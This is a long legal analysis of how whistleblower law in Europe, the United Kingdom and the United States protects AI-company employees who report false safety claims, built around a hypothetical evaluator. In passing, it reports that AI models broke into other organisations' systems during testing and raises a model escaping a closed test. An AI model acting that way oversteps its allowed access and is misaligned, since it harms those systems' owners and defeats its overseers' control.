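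Halet first lost in the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2021), where a smaller panel found that the documents were not important enough to justify the harm to PwC. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by twelve votes to five in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) and awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs. It kept the six criteria but refined several.

The most important refinement for AI employees concerns the public interest. The judges described three categories of information that a whistleblower may be justified in revealing, in descending order of weight:

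- Unlawful acts. An AI developer that illegally lied to a regulator would belong here.
- Acts that are lawful but "reprehensible". A developer that released a model in breach of its own published safety policy might be an example.
- Matters that cause a public debate about whether the public interest is being harmed. An employee might reveal a lawful plan to build a system that many experts consider too dangerous.

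It is unclear how far the last category applies to AI developers. The judges described it as information about "the functioning of public authorities". They said separately that information about private companies can be of public interest "in certain cases", such as when it concerns commercial practices or directors' accountability. Four of the dissenting judges read this to mean that the new category could cover companies, and objected that almost anything can cause a debate, even a politician's health. They would have relied only on the "reprehensible" category for Halet's disclosures.

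An employee at an AI developer would be wise to present her disclosure as a report of misconduct where she can. Under Halet, she has a stronger claim if she reports that the company broke its safety promise than if she reports that people disagree about whether a model should exist.

The Grand Chamber also relaxed the preference for internal reporting when the employer's normal business is lawful but objectionable. Halet could go straight to the media because asking his managers to stop preparing legal tax returns would have achieved nothing. An engineer who objects to her company's main product could make a similar argument.

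The information also does not have to be new. The Luxembourg appeal court had counted it against Halet that an earlier leak had already started the debate on tax. The Grand Chamber replied that someone may need to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts, and that the public interest can extend beyond one country. Both points would help a second employee who confirms an earlier warning about a model used worldwide.

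The judges' change to the harm criterion is less helpful to whistleblowers. National courts must now count every harmful effect of a disclosure, including harm to third parties and the public as well as the employer. In Halet's case, this meant adding the harm to PwC's clients, the theft of data and the breach of professional secrecy. Halet still won, but a court might find greater harm in the disclosure of an AI developer's test records, because some of them, unlike tax returns, could help someone build a weapon.

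### Judgments since 2023

The European Court of Human Rights' overview *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, which its registry updated on 28 February 2026, lists several relevant judgments from 2024, including the one in Aghajanyan's case, and none from later.

*Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) concerned a man who wrote privately to a former colleague's superiors, accusing the colleague of corruption. The Armenian courts ordered him to pay damages for defamation, and the authorities seized his flat and car. The European Court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The parties later settled the question of compensation (*Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia*, European Court of Human Rights, 2025).

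The case extends protection beyond dismissal to a ruinous damages award, the punishment that a former employee of an AI developer has most reason to fear. The registry also cites the judgment as showing that a whistleblower may have obtained the information after leaving the job. Someone who has left a developer and then learns from old colleagues about a falsified test might therefore qualify.

The court found no violation, however, in Boronyák v. Hungary (2024), where an actor had to pay a fine for breaking a confidentiality clause by telling journalists about the terms of his contract. It did not treat him as a whistleblower, because he was not exposing wrongdoing and was not one of a small group who knew the facts. An AI employee who revealed only her salary would be in much the same position, but one who revealed a clause threatening to cancel vested equity, as OpenAI's once did, could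 argue that the clause itself was the wrongdoing.

Gadzhiyev and Gostev v. Russia (2024) concerned a police officer and a Moscow Metro employee whose employers had dismissed them for publicly criticising their departments. The court found a violation. It treated the case mainly as one about public-sector irregularities, though it took its whistleblower rulings into account.

### The evaluator's case under the six criteria

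If the evaluator worked in a Council of Europe country and the company dismissed her for what she told her manager, she would first have to establish that this was the reason. Gawlik's hospital and Aghajanyan's factory openly cited their employees' disclosures as the reason for dismissing them. If a developer claimed to be cutting costs, she would have to prove its motive in a national court before the six criteria could help her.

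She told a superior first, as the court prefers. Her position would be weaker if she had gone straight to the press. The court has refused to treat people as whistleblowers when they knew of an internal channel, did not use it and could not convincingly explain why, such as by showing that the channel did not work or that they faced a real risk of retaliation. The exception in Halet might not help her, because it covers normal, lawful business practices that managers would have no reason to stop, and publishing false test results is not one of them.

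Now that her manager has ignored her and the company has dismissed her, she has a much better case for reporting outside the company. Going to an authority would still be safer than going to a newspaper, because the court has described public disclosure as a last resort. The court has softened this position by citing the Council of Europe's 2014 Recommendation, which sets no fixed order of reporting channels. If her country has no authority that could understand a weapons test, she could argue that the press was the only realistic option.

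The public interest is her strongest point. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon threatens people's lives, and the company told the public that the danger did not exist. She does not need to show that the false report was illegal, because a court would almost certainly call it reprehensible. If it did break a law, her disclosure would carry even more weight.

Her evidence is strong too, because she ran the test herself and the test record contradicts the published report. But the company might have retrained the model and tested it again without telling her, in which case the published result could be true of the version it released. After Gawlik, she has to check for this kind of explanation, although she does not have to be right in the end. If she could have checked in a file on the company's system and did not, she could lose for the same reason that Gawlik did.

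How much harm an employee causes depends on what she reveals and to whom. A conversation with her manager discloses nothing to outsiders. If she told a journalist that the model had failed and that the company had lied, the company's reputation would suffer, but largely because of its own conduct. The Armenian courts erred partly by upholding Aghajanyan's dismissal without identifying any harm to the factory, so a developer should have to do more than say that its secrets are valuable.

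Disclosing more trade secrets than she needed to would count against her. Details of the model's design or the company's testing methods could help competitors and add little to her warning. Copying files without permission would also count against her, although Halet took documents and still won.

Publishing dangerous technical detail is the greatest risk to an employee's case. Article 10 allows states to restrict speech for public safety, among other reasons, and judges must now consider harm to everyone. If she published a model's instructions for making a weapon, a court could easily decide that she had endangered the people she meant to protect. She could avoid this by withholding the instructions from the public.

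The evaluator should not have difficulty showing good faith, but the company would probably look for another motive. The court considers grudges and personal gain, which the 2014 Recommendation does not. In Norman v. the United Kingdom (2021), a prison officer who had sold information to a journalist did not count as a whistleblower. An AI employee in a pay dispute, or hoping for a financial reward, could expect questions about it. The evaluator went to her manager first, which would help her.

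The last criterion also favours her. The court regards dismissal without notice as the heaviest sanction in employment law, and it considers the combined effect of several sanctions. If the company also cancelled her equity or sued her for breach of contract, either step would make its response harder to justify.

An AI worker employed by a contractor rather than the developer could still rely on Article 10. The Grand Chamber held in Halet that protection depends on the actual working relationship, not the worker's legal status. It based that protection on the worker's duty of discretion and economic dependence, and she would owe the contractor discretion and depend on it economically. None of these cases settles what a state must do when a customer, such as the developer, pressures the employer to get rid of a worker.

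### Delay, uncertainty and distance

Applicants must use the remedies in their own country first, so a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights can come too late to be useful. Aghajanyan lost his job in 2010, lost his last national appeal in 2012, and won in Strasbourg in October 2024, eight years after he reached retirement age. According to news articles he submitted, a part of the factory where the waste was stored had exploded and caught fire in 2017. The court awarded him €4,500 but rejected his claim for €15,970 in lost salary because it saw no causal link between the violation and the loss. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended, and a few thousand euros would be small compared with the equity that some AI employees risk losing.

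A win may not end the retaliation either. Guja lost his job in 2003 and won his case in 2008, but the Prosecutor General's Office then dismissed him a second time. He had to return to Strasbourg, where the court found another violation in February 2018, as Weber reports in *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*.

The case law is therefore most useful in national courts, which are supposed to apply it themselves. Luxembourg's appeal court accepted that Article 10 could override national law, and the courts there acquitted another PwC employee of handing over a much larger set of documents. Murray (2024), in *Towards a More Conventional Approach*, calls English tribunals' use of Article 10 in unfair dismissal cases "rather inconsistent" and argues that Aghajanyan is a reason to review it.

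Even careful judges can struggle to predict the result. In Halet's case, the Luxembourg appeal court went through each of the six criteria, and the Grand Chamber praised its diligence but reached the opposite conclusion. A smaller panel had already split on the same facts. The Grand Chamber also accepts only about 5 per cent of requests for a second hearing, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Offener Brief an die Große Kammer des EGMR* (2021). It refused Gawlik's request. Foegle (2023) argued in *New Wine in Old Bottles* that even after Halet the court did not offer whistleblowers a safe route.

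This uncertainty matters most before a whistleblower speaks, because an engineer deciding whether to call a journalist has to guess how judges will weigh the public interest against harm that has not yet happened. The four dissenters in Halet said prosecutors and whistleblowers would both face "difficult choices with uncertain outcomes". A statute that lists protected subjects and channels gives the engineer a clearer answer. According to JD Supra's *Whistleblowers and confidentiality*, some of the court's criteria, such as good faith and careful verification, are also stricter than those in the EU directive or the British whistleblowing act.

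Many people in the AI industry have no protection from the court because the United States has not joined the Convention. An evaluator who works in San Francisco under American law has no state to bring a case against, even if her company sells its model throughout Europe. If the same company employed her in London and the British courts upheld her dismissal, she could bring a case against the United Kingdom.

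## What protection do AI employees have in the EU and the United Kingdom?

The whistleblower laws of the EU and the United Kingdom let a worker bring a claim against her employer, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not. The EU's law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and a specialist office receives the reports. To be protected, however, the worker must reasonably believe that her information concerns a breach of EU rules. British law protects warnings about danger even if nobody broke a rule, but the United Kingdom has no AI regulator to receive them.

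### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects only reports of certain breaches of EU law. It covers ten fields: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. Within those fields, the breach must fall under one of the EU laws named in the directive's annex. The directive also covers fraud against the EU budget and breaches of single-market rules, such as those on competition and corporate tax.

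The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within these subjects. She can report a breach that is very likely but hasn't happened yet, or an attempt to conceal a breach. She can also report a breach at another organisation she deals with through her work, so an outside tester can report the developer whose model she tests.

Companies with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel. An impartial person has to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up and, within three months of the acknowledgment, tell the worker what the company has done or plans to do. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's European subsidiary with 30 staff might not need a channel. The ban on retaliation applies to companies of any size.

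A worker can report directly to an authority without using the internal channel first. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report, and normally three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An authority that cannot deal with the report must pass it to one that can. The directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

An employee can go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. Three months is a long time to wait if the model is already on sale. But she can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or is unlikely to work, perhaps because the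 authority is colluding with the company.

The court presumes that any harm an employee suffers after reporting was retaliation, whichever channel she used. She may also reveal trade secrets where necessary, which would normally allow her to disclose the result of a failed test but not the model's source code. An authority that receives trade secrets may use them only to follow up the report.

Under the directive, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. Governments must penalise employers that retaliate, obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits. They must also penalise people who knowingly report false information.

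### How the AI Act extends the directive

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the whistleblower directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them, according to the text in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. A worker therefore doesn't have to fit a breach of the AI Act into one of the directive's ten fields.

The most useful duties for staff at frontier developers are those on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), companies must document all such models. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, hacking and loss of control. In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, give the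 example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

The protection began on 2 August 2026, the general start date set by Article 113 of the act. Some parts of the act had earlier or later dates, but Article 87 was not among them. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties on "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not change Article 87 or its start date. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

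The postponement still affects whistleblowers indirectly, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it. An engineer who finds that a recruitment system has poor human oversight may have no breach of the high-risk rules to report until December 2027, though she might be able to report a breach of data protection law. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Whether a report about a model concerns a breach can therefore depend on when the model went on the market.

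### What protected staff before August 2026

Before that date, the directive protected an AI employee only if her report concerned a subject it already covered. Koivula and Koch suggest product safety, consumer protection, data protection and information security as subjects that could apply. A report that a chatbot had leaked users' medical details would clearly have qualified, but a report that a developer had not properly assessed the risk of biological weapons might not have.

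The Commission warned that protection would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act breaches before 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that the Commission gave a similar warning to people who broke non-disclosure agreements.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) took a broader view of the directive, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that it already covered the AI Act because the Act is itself a product safety law. The argument is reasonable, but if it were right, Article 87 would have added little. An employee would have been unwise to risk her job on it. It is also unclear whether someone who reported in July 2026 and lost her job in September would be protected.

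### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which had advised on the tool, called it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI.

People who work with a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises, can report to the office in any EU language and attach documents. They can remain anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Three staff members receive all reports, and the office has promised not to share identifying information with third parties without the whistleblower's consent. It aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback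 should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The tool accepts some reports that the law does not protect. It invites information about possible breaches of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it. A worker who uses it to report a lawful but dangerous practice may have no claim under the directive if her employer finds out and dismisses her, so her main protection would be anonymity.

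As of early 2026, AI CERTs, a certification company, had found no published figures on how much people use the Commission's reporting tool. It reported that the Commission's similar channel for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. Even a few reports about AI could be valuable, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

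The office has been able to act on reports about these models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, after models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Euronews coverage cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). An insider could tell the office which documents were missing.

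### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Commission endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

The code covers whistleblowing in its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples of how they might do this. One is to remind workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for instance on its website. Another is not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about large-scale risks, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information. The code also mentions anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable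 raising concerns.

Because these are examples, a signatory could keep its policy private and still argue that it complied. Google signed the code, and Google DeepMind has not published its policy. An earlier draft from March 2025 made non-retaliation a separate commitment.

A dismissed worker cannot sue her employer for breaking the code, and the directive gives workers in the EU much more protection. The code may matter more to staff outside the EU, because its example of non-retaliation is not limited to workers in Europe. The AI Office could ask a company why it dismissed a Californian engineer who had reported to the authorities, but it could not reinstate her.

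### Gaps in the EU's protection

The duty to address large-scale risks covers many of the dangers that worry AI employees. But it applies only to the most capable models, and a smaller model designed for biology could also be dangerous. Some harms, such as a sudden loss of jobs, are also not clearly covered by the AI Act. The Council of Europe's 2014 Recommendation, which covers threats to the public interest, would allow for warnings about such harms.

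National governments can fill this gap because the directive allows them to protect reports on more subjects. France protects reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, even if no one broke a rule. An engineer at the French developer Mistral may therefore have better protection than someone who does the same job in another EU country.

Another weak point is that the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover them, according to Constantin. The exemption doesn't include testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) noted in September that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

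*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the act applies once a company puts an AI system into service, even if only its own staff use it. But Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether a report about risks from internal use alone would qualify for protection.

This uncertainty does less harm to whistleblowers than to regulators. The AI Office must establish that the act applies before it can fine a company, but a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within the law. If specialists disagree about whether the act applies, a court should not expect an engineer to have known.

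Reports of false public statements are harder to bring under whistleblower protection. The AI Act allows fines for companies that mislead the AI Office when replying to a formal request, but it has no general ban on misleading the public about a model. A false safety claim may break consumer law if it is likely to influence people's decisions to buy the product. It may break financial law if the company's shares or bonds trade on a market, but many AI developers have no traded shares or bonds. If a private company exaggerates its safety research in a blog post that no customer relies on, an employee may have no breach to report.

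Protection also varies in strength by country. All member states had passed laws to implement the directive by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several of these laws, including in which subjects they covered and how they protected people from retaliation. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for implementing the directive late, and Germany's fine was €34 million. Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, had not yet named a body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

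Delays in updating national law could weaken Article 87 of the AI Act. The Act applies directly, but Article 87 only refers to the Whistleblower Directive, which workers normally rely on through national law. If a national law lists the EU acts it covers and the government has not added the AI Act, an employer could argue that the worker has no protection. Judges must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it.

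The largest group outside the directive's protection is staff who work outside the EU. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The directive protects a worker only if EU law governs her working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore report her employer to the AI Office for breaking EU law, but EU law doesn't stop the employer from dismissing her for it.

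### The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Many staff at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer with headquarters in London, are not covered by the directive. The United Kingdom kept EU law only as it stood on 31 December 2020, almost a year before member states had to implement the directive. British workers rely instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the country's main employment statute.

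A worker must disclose information, not just a vague accusation, and must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. She must also reasonably believe that it tends to show one of the subjects listed in the act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or the deliberate concealment of one of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list.

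The act is unusually suitable for AI because its health and safety category covers danger to anyone, anywhere in the world, even if the danger doesn't result from breaking a rule. An engineer could report that a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon even if no British law regulates the model. If the company hid that danger from the public, she could also report the cover-up.

The act is harder to apply to small chances of very large disasters. It covers a danger that exists or is "likely" to arise. In Kraus v Penna, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" in the category on legal obligations to mean more probable than not. An employer could argue that a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe falls short of that. The worker could reply that the model already puts people in danger, just as a faulty brake does before any crash. The worker's argument seems better, but it would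 be stronger if a model had failed a weapons test than if she had a general fear of losing control of AI.

Employees who report other false claims have less protection. If a company exaggerates how well its model writes code, an employee who reports it would need to believe that the company had committed fraud or broken a legal obligation, such as one under consumer law. She doesn't have to be right about the law if her belief is reasonable.

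### Which British workers the act protects

The act protects employees and many people who personally do work for a business under a contract, unless the business is really their client or customer. It also covers most agency workers, and courts have extended it to former workers. It does not cover volunteers, most job applicants, or people who are genuinely in business for themselves. The act might therefore not protect an independent researcher whom a developer pays to attack its model before release, although the EU directive would cover her as a self-employed person.

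The United Kingdom doesn't require most employers to set up an internal channel or investigate reports. But a worker can make a protected disclosure by telling the employer, without following any particular procedure, and a conversation with a manager can qualify.

The burden of proof is less favourable to whistleblowers in the UK than in the EU. An employee claiming unfair dismissal wins only if her report was the only or main reason for the dismissal. She generally has to prove that herself if she has less than two years' service, as many people at fast-growing AI companies would. For treatment short of dismissal, such as a demotion, the employer must show why it acted, and the worker wins if her report materially influenced the decision.

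A worker who wins can receive uncapped compensation, which matters if much of her pay is in equity. She can also ask a tribunal for an order that keeps her employed, or at least paid, until the full hearing. To get this order, she must apply within seven days of the dismissal and show that she will probably win. Her motive doesn't affect whether the act protects her, but a tribunal can cut her compensation by up to a quarter if she acted in bad faith.

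In the UK, a non-disclosure agreement or any other contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure. But a disclosure that is itself a crime isn't protected. An evaluator who reveals classified results from work with an intelligence agency could lose protection and face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

### Whom a British AI worker can tell

Besides her employer, a worker can report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has officially listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information is substantially true.

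None of the listed bodies specialises in AI. The Information Commissioner handles data protection, Ofcom handles online safety, and the Health and Safety Executive handles dangers to the public from work activities. The Financial Conduct Authority assesses every report within its remit, according to its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* (2026), but that remit is finance. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand a failed weapons test, but it is neither a regulator nor on the list.

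A worker could argue that a dangerous model falls under the Health and Safety Executive, since the developer's staff created the danger at work. The Executive has more experience with factories and building sites, and would probably need help to assess the report. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for subjects that other listed bodies cover, but they cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

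Anyone else, including a journalist or the AI Security Institute, counts as a wider audience, and stricter conditions apply. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in the circumstances. She must normally also have told her employer or a prescribed person already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the matter is exceptionally serious. A model that helps people make biological weapons would probably qualify, but the worker could not be certain until a tribunal decided her case.

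### Proposals for reform

The simplest British reform would be to put the AI Security Institute, or a new AI regulator, on the list of prescribed persons. Ministers can change the list without a new act of Parliament. The institute would need to be willing to take on the role, which might complicate its work with developers that voluntarily give it access to models. A bill that the Conservative peer Chris Holmes reintroduced in March 2025 would create an AI authority that could receive whistleblowers' reports. In 2024 the government promised rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

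Other proposals would change whistleblower law for every industry. The charity Protect wants the law to require employers to investigate reports and to cover more kinds of worker. In 2022 the Liberal Democrat peer Susan Kramer introduced a bill to replace the 1998 act and create an Office of the Whistleblower, but it did not become law. A general office could protect an AI engineer from retaliation, but it would still need someone with the technical knowledge to understand her test results.

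The EU has the expert office, but its whistleblower directive needs to cover more subjects. The directive required the Commission to assess by December 2025 whether to extend it to more areas of EU law. An extension would help only where the reported conduct breaks an existing rule. After the summer's break-ins, some lawmakers and legal experts asked whether the AI Act should cover models that are still in testing, according to MLex. If it did, Article 87 would automatically protect people who reported breaches of the new rules.

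*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide mainly for American legislators, recommends protecting reports of danger regardless of how the danger arises, and giving the agencies that receive them access to technical experts. The United Kingdom comes close to meeting the first recommendation, and the EU's AI Office comes close to meeting the second.

### The evaluator's case in the EU

The evaluator, dismissed after telling her manager about a false safety report, would have a good argument that she reported a breach. If the model is among the most advanced, the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce the risk of biological weapons, although no law required it to run that particular test. Releasing the model after a failed test, without fixing the problem, may break that duty, and the false report looks like an attempt to conceal the breach. If the model is less capable,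 she would probably have to rely on consumer law, and her case would be much weaker.

Her greater difficulty is that she told only her manager. The directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any communication of a breach within an organisation, but it protects people who report "in accordance with" its rules on internal channels. An employer could argue that a conversation with a manager doesn't count if the company had a formal channel. She could rely on the broad definition and on any more generous national law, such as Ireland's, which protects disclosures to the employer. Elsewhere, her protection could depend on whether she had used the formal channel.

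The company might also argue that she was only doing her job, since evaluators routinely report failed tests. Ganz and Koch want laws to reject this argument explicitly. The argument should fail under the directive, which has no exception for reports that are part of someone's work. Still, she would be safer if she had made clear that she was reporting a false statement and not just a test result.

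If her conversation counts as a report, the court would presume that the company dismissed her for it. If it doesn't, a later report to the AI Office cannot make the dismissal unlawful, because the company could not have retaliated against a report she had not yet made. The later report would still protect her from new retaliation, such as a lawsuit over trade secrets. She could probably also go to the press immediately, because a model on the market that helps people make biological weapons may be an imminent danger.

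The directive is unusually helpful if she works for a contractor. It protects her from the contractor, and it also protects the contractor itself, because it covers organisations that a whistleblower works for. Its list of forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services early. If the developer cancelled the testing contract because of her report, the contractor could have a claim of its own, which neither the 2014 Recommendation nor the case law of the European Court of Human Rights clearly provides. The contractor would therefore have less reason to dismiss her to please the developer, though it might still fear losing the next contract.

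### The evaluator's case in the United Kingdom

If the evaluator worked in London, her conversation with her manager would almost certainly be a protected disclosure. She gave specific information about a danger to people's health and safety, and about the company's concealment of it. She would not need to identify any rule that the company had broken or use a formal channel.

If the company then said that it had dismissed her to cut costs, and she had worked there for only a year, she would need to prove that her report was the main reason. The timing would help her, as would any emails the company had to hand over. She should see a lawyer at once, because she would have only seven days to ask for an order that keeps her employed or paid.

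She could still warn others after her dismissal. The Health and Safety Executive might accept her report but not know how to act on it. Since she had already told her employer, she could also go to a journalist if that was reasonable in the circumstances.

If a contractor employed her, she could bring the same claim against the contractor, because the act covers wrongdoing by other organisations. She could also report directly to the developer, since the danger was its responsibility. She could bring a claim against the developer only if it had largely set the terms of her work, as it might for an agency worker in its office. If the developer cancelled its contract with an independent testing company, the act would give neither her nor the company a claim against the developer.

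## Does US federal law protect reports of false claims about AI?

US federal law protects some employees who report that their company made false claims about AI, mainly when the claims may have deceived investors or cost the government money. Employees who report that their company misled its users or the general public often have no federal protection.

Most American employment is at will, and no general federal whistleblower law covers private companies, so federal law protects an AI employee's report only if it falls under a law that Congress wrote for another subject. For a false claim about a model, securities law is usually the closest fit. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies with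 AI products if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules.

### Which AI developers the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers

The act covers companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, which mostly means companies with shares on a stock exchange. It also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent company's accounts.

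More AI employees came under the act in 2026, when their employers went public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed their shares long ago. OpenAI appears to have remained private.

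An employee's protection can therefore depend on when her employer went public. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, lost his job in September 2025, nine months before SpaceX's listing, so the act would probably not have helped him. An xAI engineer who reported the same concerns today could try to use it.

Courts have generally refused to apply the act to people who work abroad, so Google DeepMind's staff in London would probably have to rely on British law.

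The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers some people who work for private contractors. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court let two employees of private firms that managed mutual funds bring claims. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own, so if the act had excluded the managers' staff, it would have protected no insiders who reported fraud at the funds.

### What the employee must reasonably believe

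The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank, or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. She has to believe it herself, and the belief has to make sense for someone with her training who knew the same facts. She doesn't have to name the law or prove that the company broke it.

Safety staff may find it hard to connect the problems they report to shareholder fraud. In Nielsen v. AECOM (2014), Christian Nielsen, a fire safety engineer, had complained that his company was letting designs be marked as approved without proper review. The Second Circuit appeals court ruled against him because he had not plausibly connected the problem to fraud on shareholders. An AI engineer who reports a faked safety test could lose for the same reason, even if she is right about the test.

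An employee would have a stronger claim if she could explain why investors would care. Securities law concerns "material" facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A failed weapons test could qualify because it might lead to lawsuits, new restrictions or the loss of large customers. A slightly exaggerated score on a coding test probably would not.

Federal law can protect an employee who reports a false claim at one company but not an employee who reports the same claim at another. If a publicly traded developer announces that its chatbot passed a safety test it failed, investors can pay more for the shares as a result, so an employee could reasonably call the announcement securities fraud. If a private developer makes the same claim on its website, perhaps no investor relies on it.

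If the private developer repeats the sentence to investors in a funding round, it may commit securities fraud, because the ban on such fraud also covers private shares. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still would not protect the employee who reported this to her manager, because her employer has no registered securities.

A lie to users might count as wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money through false statements sent electronically. A listed developer that sold subscriptions by making safety claims it knew were false could fit that description. However, courts have disagreed about whether a report of wire fraud must also concern harm to shareholders. The argument for protection is weaker still if the product is free or the company made the claim to influence legislators, since the company may not have been trying to obtain anyone's money.

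The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that mislead their customers. But the FTC Act, which gives it this power, doesn't protect an employee who reports the deception. No general federal law forbids a developer from publishing a false safety report, although California bans some false statements about catastrophic risk.

### Bringing a claim

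The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports to a supervisor, to someone at the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to a member of Congress. It doesn't protect a report to a newspaper or to an outside safety group such as METR.

A worker has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court. She can win her job back, with lost pay and legal costs, and the department can order the company to reinstate her while the case continues. The company cannot force her into arbitration under a clause she signed before the dispute.

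Since the Supreme Court's ruling in Murray v. UBS, a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove retaliatory intent. The Court explained that an employer could be liable even if it bore no grudge and moved an employee because it thought she would be happier elsewhere. An AI developer that took a safety researcher off her project after she made a report could not defend itself just by showing that it meant well. She would still have to prove that the report helped to cause the move.

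### Why the Dodd-Frank Act requires a report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave whistleblowers a stronger claim than they had under Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker who wins can receive twice her lost pay. She can sue directly in federal court, and she usually has six years to do so.

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Paul Somers, a former vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, could not sue under the act. He had told only senior managers about his suspicions before the company dismissed him. The judges relied on the definition and on the law's purpose of getting people to tell the SEC what they knew. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

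The ruling disadvantages employees who go to their employer first, as most do. Under the SEC's rules, a worker is protected only if she reports to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happens, so one who waits to see how her manager responds may report too late to be protected.

Dodd-Frank matters most to staff at private AI developers because its ban on retaliation also covers unlisted companies. An engineer at a private company who learns that executives lied to investors about a model can gain protection by reporting the lie to the SEC in writing. She would need to reasonably believe that the lie may have broken securities law, so a lie told only to users would usually not be enough.

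### Contracts and trade secrets

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements concerned this rule.

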